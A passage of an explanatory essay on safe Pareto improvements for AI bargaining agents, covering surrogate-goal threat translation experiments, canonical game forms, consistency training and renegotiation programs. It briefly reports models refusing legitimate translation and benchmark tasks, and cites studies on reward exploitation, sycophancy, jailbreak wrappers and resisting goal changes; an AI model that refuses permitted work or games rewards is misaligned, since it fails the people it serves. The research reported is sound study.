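| Translation | The same text | The author will leave the publisher, at a cost to herself of $500,000, unless it adds $300,000 |
| Answer | Only the translated text | A decision to give in or refuse |

A model's context is all the text available to it when it responds. In the last step, the context doesn't mention burning money or surrogate goals, so the model has no reason to treat the threat as harmless. There is also no explanation of surrogate goals that could lead the model to write in the style of a game theory text.

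If detection and translation are perfect, the correspondence holds by construction. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent gives in when it reads the text x with its usual instructions. Write d for the default threat, s for the surrogate threat and T(s) for the translation of s. If T(s) is exactly the text of d, the agent gives in to the surrogate threat with probability

p(T(s)) = p(d).

This is true of any model, however irrational, and any sampling settings. A bias toward the first option or an overreaction to the word "lawyer" affects both cases equally. The method resembles Oesterheld and Conitzer's thought experiment, in which representatives look up isomorphic games on the same page of a book. Canonical forms apply the same idea to whole games.

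In practice, both steps can fail. Suppose the detector recognizes a surrogate threat with probability h. The agent then gives in with probability

h · p(T(s)) + (1 − h) · p(s).

An agent that gives in to 60% of default threats will give in to only 57% of surrogate threats if the detector misses 5% of them. This assumes that the translation is perfect and that the agent always refuses surrogate threats it sees untranslated. In the earlier example, where withdrawal is worth $100 to Alice and carrying out either threat costs her $100, this drop is enough to make her threaten the advertising campaign again. If Bob lets her burn $80 instead of $100, the detector can miss about 7% of surrogate threats before she has a reason to switch.

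Alice also wants the detector to recognize her threat, so she has no reason to phrase it obscurely. Bob could publish the wording that his detector accepts. The current wording covers only banknotes, so if Alice threatened to destroy $100 of cryptocurrency, Bob's agent would probably ignore her.

Translation errors are harder to rule out by agreement, and the scenarios made translation easier than it may be in practice. In the published examples, the background already mentions the default threat. The restaurant owner knows what it would cost ScamCo to spread rumors before ScamCo threatens anything, and the publisher's text even says that the author chose to burn money instead of leaving. The translator only has to connect the threat to this background. If the background doesn't mention a default threat, the translator has to invent one, and the agent's response may depend on how much harm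 the translator imagines $500,000 would pay for.

The fourth method replaces the translator with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 pairs of surrogate and default threats. The researchers tested it on the other 30 scenarios. This translator needs no examples in its prompt, and its training does not change the model that answers.

Translation shows that an agent can respond to a surrogate threat without really having a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* says that, in general, such policies don't require the agent to change its preferences broadly, as long as it is equally likely to give in to both kinds of threat. The agent doesn't need to understand SPIs either, which is an advantage over the explanatory prompt, because DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs even when given substantial background.

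### Results

The table compares the explanatory prompt, fine-tuning and the three-step method. The first two rows use the unbiased estimate of the squared difference from the baseline. For non-threat scenarios, the researchers took the square root of the average squared difference to get the typical change in probability.

| Measure | Explanatory prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
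| Match between surrogate and default threats | Much worse than the others | Closest | Close second |
| Change in response to default threats | Large | None detected | None detected |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied by model | Generally no increase | No increase across models |
| Typical change when nobody makes a threat | Just over 5 points with reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | 1 to 5 points at most, depending on the model |
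| Change in benchmark scores | Large drops for some models | Little or none | Little or none |

The estimates for default threats were negative for both fine-tuning and the three-step method, and any change was too small to distinguish from sampling noise. One would expect this for the three-step method, because a default threat reaches the agent in its original form unless the detector mistakes it for a surrogate threat. The explanatory prompt, by contrast, is always present, so it can affect the response even when the agent is instructed to ignore it.

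The same difference probably explains most of the side effects. With the explanatory prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some benchmarks, mainly because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4's scores did not suffer. So a more capable model was not necessarily more robust. The figure of about 9 points for fine-tuning comes from models that also had the explanatory prompt, so it does not measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a change of more than 10 points unacceptable in most circumstances.

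Fine-tuning matched the default responses slightly better than the three-step method did, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which was also the model that had trouble with the three-step method. It refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios remained, probably because translating meant turning a harmless threat into a harmful one. The refused scenarios may well have involved the nastiest threats, in which case the remaining 55 are unrepresentative. The results do not show whether fine-tuning would also have come first with a stronger model.

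In actual use, a refused translation could change how Bob's agent responds to Alice. The translation prompt tells the model to return the text unchanged if it cannot do the task. The agent would then see the surrogate threat untranslated and probably refuse it. A more cautious design would stop and alert Bob.

Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects. Its advantage is also more likely to carry over to newer models, since the argument for it depends on accurate detection and translation rather than on how a particular model responds to training or a long prompt. But the experiment does not show that using separate contexts caused the improvement. The researchers thought it would be interesting to test a single prompt that told the model to detect, translate and answer in one chain of reasoning, but they did not run this comparison.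 In early fine-tuning trials, they asked the model to determine first whether it faced a surrogate threat, but this did not improve the results.

Fine-tuning on the model's own responses beat fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses to default threats across the measures. This is somewhat surprising, because developers often improve models by training them on the output of stronger ones. The researchers gave each version the same number of responses, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The model's own responses may work better because its reasoning already leads to its own decisions, whereas GPT-4's reasoning can introduce new habits along with the desired rates. The aim of outcome correspondence is to preserve how the agent already behaves, so better reasoning can be a disadvantage.

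Some models also misread the surrogate goal. They took "burning money" figuratively, to mean wasting it, so they gave in to some pointless threats, such as threats to spend money on something useless. The researchers found such errors by reading the models' reasoning, and they revised their prompts several times. A different surrogate goal would probably require the same checks and revisions.

To check whether the methods changed a model's goals more broadly, the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, such as one that wants powerful positions. Agreement changed little or not at all, although GPT-4 refused to respond far more often when given the explanatory prompt. The test is limited because only 197 of the 2,200 sampled statements received a valid response from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts,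 3 about resisting changes to one's goals, and none about acquiring wealth.

### Testing on a different kind of threat

Bob's agent will meet threats that differ from its training data. The researchers therefore also trained GPT-3.5 on only the 69 scenarios in which carrying out the default threat would be immoral for reasons beyond economic harm, for example because it would injure somebody or spread lies, and tested it on the 32 scenarios without this feature. The training data again came from GPT-4's responses to default threats.

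The researchers report that fine-tuning gave the closest match, but they do not discuss this experiment separately. It had only 32 test scenarios, too few to rule out moderate errors. If the agent gives in about half the time and the researchers sample each threat 20 times, the average squared difference has a standard error of about 0.006. A typical shift of 8 percentage points would produce a squared difference of about that size, so it could easily go unnoticed.

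The test scenarios were also fairly similar to the training scenarios. GPT-4 wrote both sets, and the surrogate threat in every scenario was to burn money. An agent that passes might still fail when the threatener is another AI agent, when the threat develops over a week of messages, or when the stakes are far larger than in training.

### Richer conflicts and adaptive opponents

Conflicts with more possible responses or a third party are harder to test and also harder to translate, because the model that answers believes a false story. If it writes its own reply, it might warn ScamCo that spreading rumors is illegal, although ScamCo has only threatened to burn money. Something would have to translate the reply back and keep both versions of the story consistent for the rest of the negotiation.

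The researchers built every surrogate threat to match a default threat that the threatener could make. Suppose a stranger who cannot harm Bob threatens to burn $100. There is no matching default threat, so Bob's agent should refuse. But the detector only checks for a threat to burn the threatener's own money, and the translator would turn the stranger's threat into a threat to harm Bob. If Bob's agent gives in, the surrogate goal has created a new way to extort him. A safer procedure would first check whether the threatener could have carried out the translated threat.

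None of the threateners in the experiment adapted to the agent. The researchers prepared scenarios with aggressive, calm, subtle and obvious threats, and an option that let the threatener argue that burning money should matter to the target, but their reported results use none of them. Both threats also cost the threatener the same amount. The experiment therefore does not address Baumann's concern about private information, where the two sides disagree about which threat is more attractive.

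*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* points out that a threatener who wants the largest possible threat may threaten the surrogate goal and the original goal together, even if the target cares more about the surrogate. For example, Alice might threaten to burn $100 and also spend $100 on negative advertising. A translator would presumably turn this into a threat of a $200 advertising campaign, and if the agent refused, Bob would still suffer a real $100 campaign. Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal without an upper limit may be safer than an all-or-nothing one, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere. Burning money fits this suggestion because Alice can increase the amount she threatens to burn.

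## Building invariance into the agent

The translator in the surrogate-goal experiment replaced an unfamiliar threat with an ordinary one before the agent responded. A program can similarly convert whole games into a canonical form, so that the agent receives the same text for all isomorphic versions of a game.

### One table for both games

The program needs four steps.

1. Delete strictly dominated actions until none are left.
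2. Rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting that player's lowest remaining payoff and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest.
3. Write out the table for every possible order of the actions, read each table row by row as a list of numbers, and keep the list that comes first in numerical order.
4. Call the actions "action 1", "action 2" and so on.

In Chicken, step 1 removes the option to concede. This has to come before the rescaling, because conceding gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and would widen the range of that player's payoffs. Step 2 rescales a payoff u to (u + 9)/14 in the original game and (u + 2)/7 in the token game.

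| Outcome for a player | Original game | Token game | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 | −2 | 0 |
| Only the opponent dares | 1 | 3 | 0.714 |
| Both swerve | 3 | 4 | 0.857 |
| Only this player dares | 5 | 5 | 1 |

There are four possible orders of the actions. The list that puts daring first for both players starts with the lowest number, so daring becomes action 1. Both games end up as this table:

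| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0.714 |
| **Action 2** | 0.714, 1 | 0.857, 0.857 |

Both games now use the same prompt, so any model chooses action 1 with the same probability in each. The agent is now much like the representative with the book of games, with the model supplying the recommendation on each page.

The rescaling works for every pair of isomorphic games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that any isomorphism must match a player's highest payoff in one game with their highest in the other, and their lowest with their lowest, which leaves only one possible factor and constant. A player whose remaining payoffs are all equal needs a special rule, such as setting them all to 0. Cooperation rates in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* shifted substantially across payoff scales, so the choice of scale may still affect how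 a language model plays, but both games now use the same one. Principals who prefer whole numbers can multiply the table by 7, which gives 0, 5, 6 and 7, and a program can always use the smallest multiplier that removes the fractions.

Step 3 can be slow. If two players have three actions each, there are 36 orders to compare, and with nine actions each there are about 132 billion. Faster methods exist, but *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that deciding whether two games are isomorphic is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem. Computing a canonical form is at least as hard, because we could then check whether two games are isomorphic by comparing their canonical forms.

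This is rarely an obstacle for SPIs. Tewolde and colleagues' result holds even for two players, but the problem becomes tractable when each player has a bounded number of actions. Principals who built the transformed game from the original also already know which actions correspond, so they only have to put both tables in the same order.

### Averaging over relabelings

A canonical form makes a bias toward the first action the same in both games, but doesn't remove it. Averaging does. Let S be the set of all ways to assign labels and positions to the actions, and write sG for the game G under the relabeling s. If p(b | sG) is the probability that the agent picks the action labeled b in that version, the averaged agent chooses action a with probability

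p̄(a | G) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(s(a) | sG),

where the sum runs over all s in S.

To see that p̄ doesn't depend on the labels, suppose somebody relabels the game by t before the agent sees it. The averaged probability of the same action is then

p̄(t(a) | tG) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(s(t(a)) | s(tG)).

Applying t and then s is itself a relabeling. As s runs through S, this combination equals each relabeling in S exactly once, so the two sums have the same terms in a different order.

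With two players and fixed roles, a 2-by-2 game has 2! · 2! = 4 presentations and a 3-by-3 game has 3! · 3! = 36. Letting the players trade places doubles these numbers. The agent only has to answer one of them. If a program draws a relabeling at random, asks the agent once and translates the answer back, each action is chosen with exactly its average probability across all the presentations. For example, an agent that dares 40% of the time when daring is "A" and 20% when it is "B" will dare 30% of the time, whatever the principals called the actions.

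Averaging does not address payoff scale or dominated actions, so the program still has to do the first two steps of the canonical form. Averaging also works less well for wording, because nobody can list every paraphrase of a story. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested averaging scores over several paraphrases, using models that score a robot's progress on a task described in words. This reduced both the inconsistency and the error, but some inconsistency remained, and each score took several queries.

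### Networks that ignore the order of actions

One can build a network that cannot react to labels instead of correcting a model from outside. *NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) describes such a network, which takes payoff tables as input. It represents each action by a list of numbers called an embedding. All embeddings start at zero, and the network updates them repeatedly using the payoffs and the other embeddings. Every update treats its inputs as an unordered set, so an action's position in the table has no effect.

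Such a network f is equivariant, which means that relabeling the game relabels the output in the same way: f(φ(G)) = φ(f(G)) for every relabeling φ. Liu and colleagues call two actions strategically equivalent if some relabeling that leaves the game unchanged moves one to the place of the other. They prove that a deterministic equivariant network must give such actions the same embedding. If φ(G) = G, then f(G) = f(φ(G)) = φ(f(G)). Applying φ therefore leaves the embeddings unchanged, so an action must have the same embedding as the action whose place it takes.

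If Aliceland had two identical military options, for example, the network would give them equal probability. But the total probability of demanding could still change when the duplicate is added, and an SPI would need it to stay the same.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to find equilibria in random games with two players, 16 actions each, and payoffs of typical size 1. An ordinary network's solutions left some player able to gain about 0.39 by changing strategy. Putting the actions in a simple canonical order, sorted by average payoff, before giving them to the network lowered this gain to 0.28. The largest NfgTransformer reached 0.03. Sorting may help less because a tiny change in a payoff can reorder the whole table, so the network can receive very different inputs for nearly identical games.

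Their training games also used a stronger normalization than the 0–1 scale. For each action of the opponent, this normalization subtracts the player's average payoff across their own actions from each of their payoffs. This leaves the equilibria unchanged but can hide which one is better. For example, suppose a Stag Hunt pays 4 for cooperating together, 3 for playing safe and 0 for cooperating alone. After the subtraction, cooperating together pays 0.5 and playing safe together pays 1.5. An agent that treats the original and normalized games alike is consistent, but it loses a good reason to cooperate, which is that cooperating together pays more in the original game.

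The network doesn't process stories or negotiate. A language model could give it a table and act on its output, but the principals would then be relying on the network's default play instead of the model's.

### Training a model to answer consistently

Consistency training changes the language model itself. In the simplest method, a developer takes one version of a prompt as the reference and samples a response y to it from the original model. The developer then trains the model to give the same response to every other version x, by minimizing

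−Σ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training answers x with y. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) sets out this method alongside another that matches the model's internal activations instead of its responses. The most successful fine-tuning by Oesterheld and colleagues followed much the same recipe as the first, with the default threat as the reference.

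In games, the right response often has to change with the prompt. If two actions swap labels, an answer of "A" must become "B". Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cover both invariance and equivariance in one framework. Invariance requires f(g(x)) = f(x), where f(x) is the model's answer to prompt x and g changes the prompt. Equivariance requires f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ makes the corresponding change to the answer. They add that training needs another objective besides consistency, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still useless.

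*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only to give the same answer to paraphrases of a medical question learned to give one answer, such as "yes", to every question. Rewarding correct answers as well solved the problem. A bargaining agent has no correct answers to learn from, but it can be trained to match its own earlier behavior on the reference prompt, which is the behavior an SPI should preserve.

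The reported gains are real, but most come from tasks unlike bargaining. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's stated opinion or a wrapper meant to bypass safety rules. Training models to give the same responses with and without the cue protected better against the wrappers than training them to have the same activations, but matching activations caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests. In *RoParQ* (2025), fine-tuning on paraphrased questions made small models about as consistent as much larger ones.

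Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, give the best evidence on how far such training generalizes. They trained a model to answer every version of a question with the answer it had given to most versions. Across 11 classification datasets, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% on average. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 pairs. Training on only 5 or 10 prompt formats also improved agreement on formats the model had not seen.

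A majority vote suits questions with a right answer, but it would damage a bargaining agent that randomizes. An agent that demands the desert 30% of the time in every version would learn never to demand it. The versions would then agree perfectly, but Aliceland's agent would be a much softer bargainer. An older method, swarm distillation, pulls the probabilities for all versions toward their average, which is closer to what outcome correspondence requires. In Hejabi and colleagues' tests, it lowered agreement by 0.4%. Sampling many responses to the reference prompt and training on all of them should better preserve how often the agent makes each choice.

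Consistency training can also strengthen bad habits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested models with deliberately induced faults and found that the training suppressed some brittle faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but amplified sycophancy, which shows up in much the same way across prompts. The training might also amplify a habit of giving in to anything that sounds like a threat. The paper recommends correcting such habits before the training and testing for them again afterwards.

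None of these experiments trained a model on isomorphic games. Hejabi and colleagues found transfer between two formats of a classification question, which are much more alike than a border dispute and a table of tokens, so the transfer may not extend to games framed that differently.

### Interchangeable actions need a shared rule

Chicken has only one order that comes first, but some games have ties. If two countries only want to meet at the same one of two border posts, swapping the posts leaves the payoff table unchanged. Alice's program might call the northern post action 1 while Bob's calls the southern post action 1. If both agents then choose action 1, they go to different posts. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of the isomorphism assumption, a single isomorphism has to translate the play of all players together, so it isn't enough for each agent to have its own convention.

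Averaging makes this worse if each agent draws its own relabeling. The averaged agent must choose interchangeable actions equally often, so with two such actions the agents match only half the time. Language models reading the same bare matrix usually match far more often, because they all pick "Action A". The loss can be large. In an example by Tewolde and colleagues, two players get 12 if they both choose the same color from yellow, blue and green, 10 if they both choose red, and nothing otherwise. Players who can't tell the first three colors apart get only 4 on average by picking among them at random, so they should choose red.

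Research on zero-shot coordination, where separately trained agents must cooperate at their first meeting, makes the problem precise. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, analyze a method called other-play. It looks for the joint policy π with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂))],

where J is the shared payoff and each φ is a random relabeling that leaves the game unchanged, drawn separately for each player. A policy scores well only if it doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of labels, so other-play picks red in the color game.

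Other-play can still leave a tie. Suppose two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 in a round if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice. They have to choose at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can either both repeat their choice or both switch. Each policy has an expected total of 0.5, and other-play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they never match in the second round after matching in the first, and the expected total falls to −0.5.

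Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play becomes optimal for this kind of problem if everyone also uses the same tie-breaking function. They find this unsatisfying because zero-shot coordination is meant to work without arbitrary agreements. But principals who adopt an SPI are already signing an agreement, so they can add a tie-breaking rule to it. They can also have one program draw a relabeling at random and show both agents the same version. If both agents then pick "Action A", they always meet, and each border post is equally likely. Tewolde and colleagues note that such a shared random device would give the players in the color game the full 12.

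Leaving the models to break ties is risky. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one model saw a cat or a dog and used a light to signal which it was to a second model, which then guessed. A correct guess earned 10 and a wrong one lost 10. The first model could instead remove a wall and show its partner the animal, for a guaranteed total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean cat, GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each described its choice as the natural one. Renaming the signals as red and blue light, or translating the game into German, changed how some models played.

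Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy didn't help. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw. Newer models aren't reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Many programs the models wrote for the game relied on alphabetical order, which fails across languages because "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze". The ordering rule in a canonical form should therefore use payoffs rather than names.

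Hayler and colleagues had more success telling the agents, in a short shared text, to avoid arbitrary conventions. The models then consistently removed the wall. The text reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also stopped agents from forming a useful convention during play, so it can't replace a rule that breaks the tie.

### From a story to a table

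All of this assumes that a payoff table exists. A real dispute comes as letters, history and threats, and someone must decide what the actions are and how bad each outcome would be. If a language model does this, framing can affect the table before the canonical form can remove it. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), describing the same odds as gains or as losses shifted the advice of all seven models tested. The effect persisted for the three models that also received conversational rewordings. The experiment didn't measure payoff estimates, but a model whose advice changes with such wording may well fill in a table differently too.

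Suppose one wording leads the model to score a clash in Chicken as −12 instead of −9. The two middle payoffs on the 0–1 scale become 0.765 and 0.882 instead of 0.714 and 0.857, so the prompts no longer match. The error could be worse in the Demand Game, where a model that reads the instructions for the transformed game might enter a clash of leaders at its true value of 1 instead of the −3 that the commissions are supposed to use. Demanding then dominates refraining, so the program deletes the option to refrain.

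The principals can avoid such mismatches by writing a table for the original game and calculating the transformed game's table from it, without a second story. Any misjudgment then affects both tables alike, so the correspondence still holds.

However, the token game may not be an improvement if the table's values are wrong. In Chicken's token game, when only Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes and receives 3. If the table values conceding at 0 for Player 2 but its true value is −4, Player 2 ends up with −1 instead of the 1 it would have got by swerving in the original game. This happens even though the agents play both games identically. Each side also has a reason to misstate its own entries, so the parties may end up bargaining over the table's values instead of the desert.

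### Context that principals want respected

A canonical form guarantees that the agent plays equivalent tables the same way. But if Aliceland would otherwise have given its agent the full story of the oil and the armies, its real default is how the agent plays given that story. The agent can play quite differently when given only the table, as Grok 4.1 Fast did in Chicken. The principals therefore have to either use the table for the original game too and accept the resulting play as their default, or test how far that play departs from play based on the story.

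Principals may not want an agent that is invariant to framing. If Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma stories because they involved harm to outsiders, the bare matrix left out a harm that a decent principal would want the agent to consider.

Principals can write some of what they care about into the payoffs. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in which a principal counts the harm from its own defection as a loss of 3. Defecting now gives it 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperating still gives 3 and 0, so it is now the dominant action, and the agent will find it in the table. A treaty that forbids an action is even easier to handle, because the principals can delete that action before the program runs. A wish to treat an old ally generously is harder to express as a number.

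For such cases, the principals can put the same passage of context above the canonical table in both games. The prompts remain identical, so the agent still plays both games alike. It also can't tell from the prompt whether a clash would be harmless, which removes one reason to be bolder in the transformed game. But the passage has to be true of both games. The principals can mention the alliance, the treaty and whose geologists found the oil, but they can't say that soldiers will die in a clash, because in one of the games they won't. An agent that refuses to risk lives would need that information, so a principal who wants such an agent can't hide the difference between the games from it.

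## Arrangements that ask less of the agent

The principals can let the agents choose as usual in the original game and then change the outcomes those choices lead to. The agents never play a second game, so they cannot play it differently from the original.

### Replacing the outcome afterwards

Suppose each commission in the Demand Game gives its parliament a sealed instruction to demand or refrain, expecting an army to back it up. Without telling the commissions, the parliaments have agreed to send leaders instead of armies if both instructions are to demand, and otherwise to follow the instructions. The commissions have actually made their default choices, so the correspondence holds by construction, without the elimination or isomorphism assumptions.

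Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that such a replacement exists whenever the original game, after elimination, contains an outcome that the players could improve on without hurting anyone. The replacement can be a lottery. For example, DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two parties who, instead of fighting over a territory, hold a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

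This suits language models, because software can hold an agent's choice before carrying it out. The agent reads the original prompt, with the original story, labels and numbers. Framing still affects what it does by default, but there is no second prompt that could make it behave differently.

The other side has to verify that the recorded choice is the real default. If Bobbesia could write its instruction after hearing about the swap, it would write "demand", because a clash would no longer harm it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call it a strong assumption that players can credibly reveal their defaults. One of their examples is a player who already intends to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Principals with AI agents could ask a third party to run both agents on agreed prompts and record the answers.

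Keeping the agents ignorant may be difficult. A model could have read about the agreement during training, and an agent with memory might notice that wars never happen. If the agents know about the swap, the principals are again assuming that this will not change how the agents play.

A partial swap can then make things worse. Suppose war is worth −5 to each country, and the parliaments replace it with a lottery that leads to war one time in three and otherwise to a harmless clash worth 1. The lottery is worth −1 to each country on average. If the commissions know this and play the mixed equilibrium, each demands half the time instead of one time in six. War breaks out in 8.3% of cases instead of 2.8%, and each country's expected payoff falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

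Sometimes only one side can commit to a replacement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a game in which Player 1 chooses between T1 and T2 by default, and Player 2 between C1 and C2. Player 1 commits to play R1 whenever it would have played T1, and R2 whenever it would have played T2. Player 2 then does better with two other actions, F1 and F2.

| Default outcome | Payoffs | Replacement | Payoffs |
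|---|---|---|---|
| (T1, C1) | 4, 2 | (R1, F1) | 5, 3 |
| (T1, C2) | 1, 1 | (R1, F2) | 3, 2 |
| (T2, C1) | 1, 1 | (R2, F1) | 2, 2 |
| (T2, C2) | 2, 4 | (R2, F2) | 3, 5 |

Player 2's payoff rises by exactly 1 in every row, so the two games are isomorphic in Player 2's payoffs. Player 1's half of the correspondence holds automatically, and only Player 2's agent has to play the new game as it would play the old one. A principal whose agent is sensitive to framing could use this design if the other side's agent is more consistent.

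### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni and colleagues build outcome replacement into the agents themselves. In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals by each naming a slot. If both name Slot 1, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each player 1. If the assistants name different slots, no meeting takes place and both players get 0.

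Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before naming a slot. If Player 1 is confident that Player 2's program will give way, Player 1's best choice is a program that always names Slot 1. If Player 2 is equally confident that Player 1's program will give way, Player 2's best choice is a program that always names Slot 2. Both players are then wrong about each other's program, and both get 0.

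A renegotiation program contains such a default program and a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones. It works as follows.

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, run the default program against it.
2. If it does, compute what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Apply both players' rules to that outcome. If the rules give the same result, play your part of it.
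4. If they give different results, play the default outcome.

Suppose both rules turn any failure to agree into a meeting in Slot 3. One default program outputs Slot 1 and the other outputs Slot 2, so both renegotiation programs output Slot 3 and each player gets 1 instead of 0. As with sealed instructions, nobody has to predict the default, because the programs compute it.

A language model could supply the default choice while ordinary code does the rest. The two sides could check the short renegotiation code and confirm which model it calls, without understanding the model. But each program computes the default separately, and a model that samples its answers might output Slot 1 in one run and Slot 2 in the other. One program would then compute a failed bargain while the other computes an agreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by considering only deterministic programs. With language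 models, both programs could take the default from one recorded run.

Player 1 can use its default program alone or add renegotiation to it. If it adds renegotiation and the other program does not renegotiate, or renegotiates to a different outcome, Player 1's program falls back on its default and should do as well as it would have without renegotiation. If the two programs' renegotiation rules agree, Player 1 does at least as well. So Player 1 never loses by adding renegotiation, and will add it if it prefers to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal.

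This argument assumes that nobody punishes a willingness to renegotiate. Read literally, a program in DiGiovanni and colleagues' example violates this assumption. The program names Slot 1 if the other program's code is exactly "always Slot 1", and otherwise names Slot 2. If Player 1 adds renegotiation to "always Slot 1", the code no longer matches, and Player 1 gets 0 instead of 3.

Suppose Player 1 assigns probability x to facing this opponent and otherwise expects one that renegotiates from Slot 2 to Slot 3. The plain program earns 3x on average and the renegotiation program earns 1 − x, so Player 1 should renegotiate only if x is below 1/4. A program that responds differently to two programs that behave the same but have different text shows something much like a framing effect. A language model that reads "this agent is willing to renegotiate" might likewise bargain harder.

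The players also have to agree on which improvement to make. If Player 1's rule turns a failed bargain into Slot 1 and Player 2's turns it into Slot 2, both still get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, and a shared selection rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The set can depend on the other program, because otherwise a player that adds a modest outcome to its set might end up with that outcome when the other side would have accepted a better one.

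Under some further assumptions, each player is willing to offer enough outcomes that both get at least as much as in their worst efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, this guarantees each player at least 1. One assumption is that the other player will not respond to a larger offer by accepting less. This is questionable because the guarantee makes holding out less risky. Suppose Player 2 thinks Player 1 will accept Slot 2 with probability y. Without the guarantee, holding out earns 3y and giving way earns 1, so Player 2 should hold out only if y is above 1/3. With the guarantee, holding out earns 3y + (1 − y), which is never less than 1.

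The theory also assumes that players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and submit their programs at the same time. Real agents may make binding demands before anyone has added a renegotiation step. DiGiovanni lists this as one reason SPIs might not be adopted, since AI systems or their overseers could lock in commitments incompatible with SPIs.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

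Token games still use a second game, but make it easier to verify that everyone follows the rules. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. After elimination, each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or with its navy. Instead, each country writes down a token move, and both reveal their moves at the same time. In the token game, every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2.

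| Token moves | Original payoffs | Token payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4. The error matters because isomorphism has to be exact. In the original game, sending the navy is the better choice if the other country sends its navy less than 23% of the time. With −5.5, this threshold would fall to 19%.

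The countries then carry out a real outcome, or a lottery over real outcomes, that produces the token payoffs. If the token payoffs are −4 each, they toss a coin to choose between war and joint control of the seaway. Observers can check the token moves, the coin toss and what the countries do next, so a court can enforce the agreement, or a country that breaks it can damage its reputation. The countries can even play the token game themselves.

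The lotteries weaken the promise that nobody ends up worse off. To produce the payoffs 5 and 2, the countries draw between an outcome worth 8 to Country 1 and −1 to Country 2, with probability 2/3, and one with those payoffs reversed. Country 1, which would have received 5 for certain, now has a one-in-three chance of ending up with −1. Token games that use only single outcomes avoid this problem, but fewer games allow them.

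Observers can see that a country played the token for "announce", but not whether it would have announced by default. The proof still relies on the elimination and isomorphism assumptions, so token games are exposed to any framing effect from a change of story, labels or scale.

In a later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld define an SPI by the payoff tables alone, using a condition they had previously derived from assumptions about behavior. An experiment on language models therefore can't disprove that a token game is an SPI under this definition, but it can show that playing the game leaves a principal worse off. Their argument for using SPIs now includes the behavioral claim that each player "should plausibly play the new game the same as the original".

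The same paper adds side payments, which can make the elimination assumption unnecessary. In one version of Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when it alone dares, and no action is dominated. With payments, the players can change each of Player 1's payoffs from v to 0.8v + 1.2 while leaving Player 2's unchanged. This SPI needs only the isomorphism assumption, but Player 1 is the only one who gains from it.

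Payments to a third party can also replace the harm of a conflict. In Chicken with its original payoffs and no option to concede, the players agree always to swerve in reality, for 3 each, and to settle the token result in money. If only one player's token is "dare", the other player pays that player 2, which gives them the usual 5 and 1. If both tokens are "dare", each player pays 12 to an outside bettor and ends up with 3 − 12 = −9, the same as after a real clash.

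The bettor pays for this arrangement in advance. If the bettor expects the mixed equilibrium, in which both players dare in one game out of 36, the right to collect 24 after a clash is worth about 0.67. Split equally, this payment gives each player about 0.33 whatever happens in the game.

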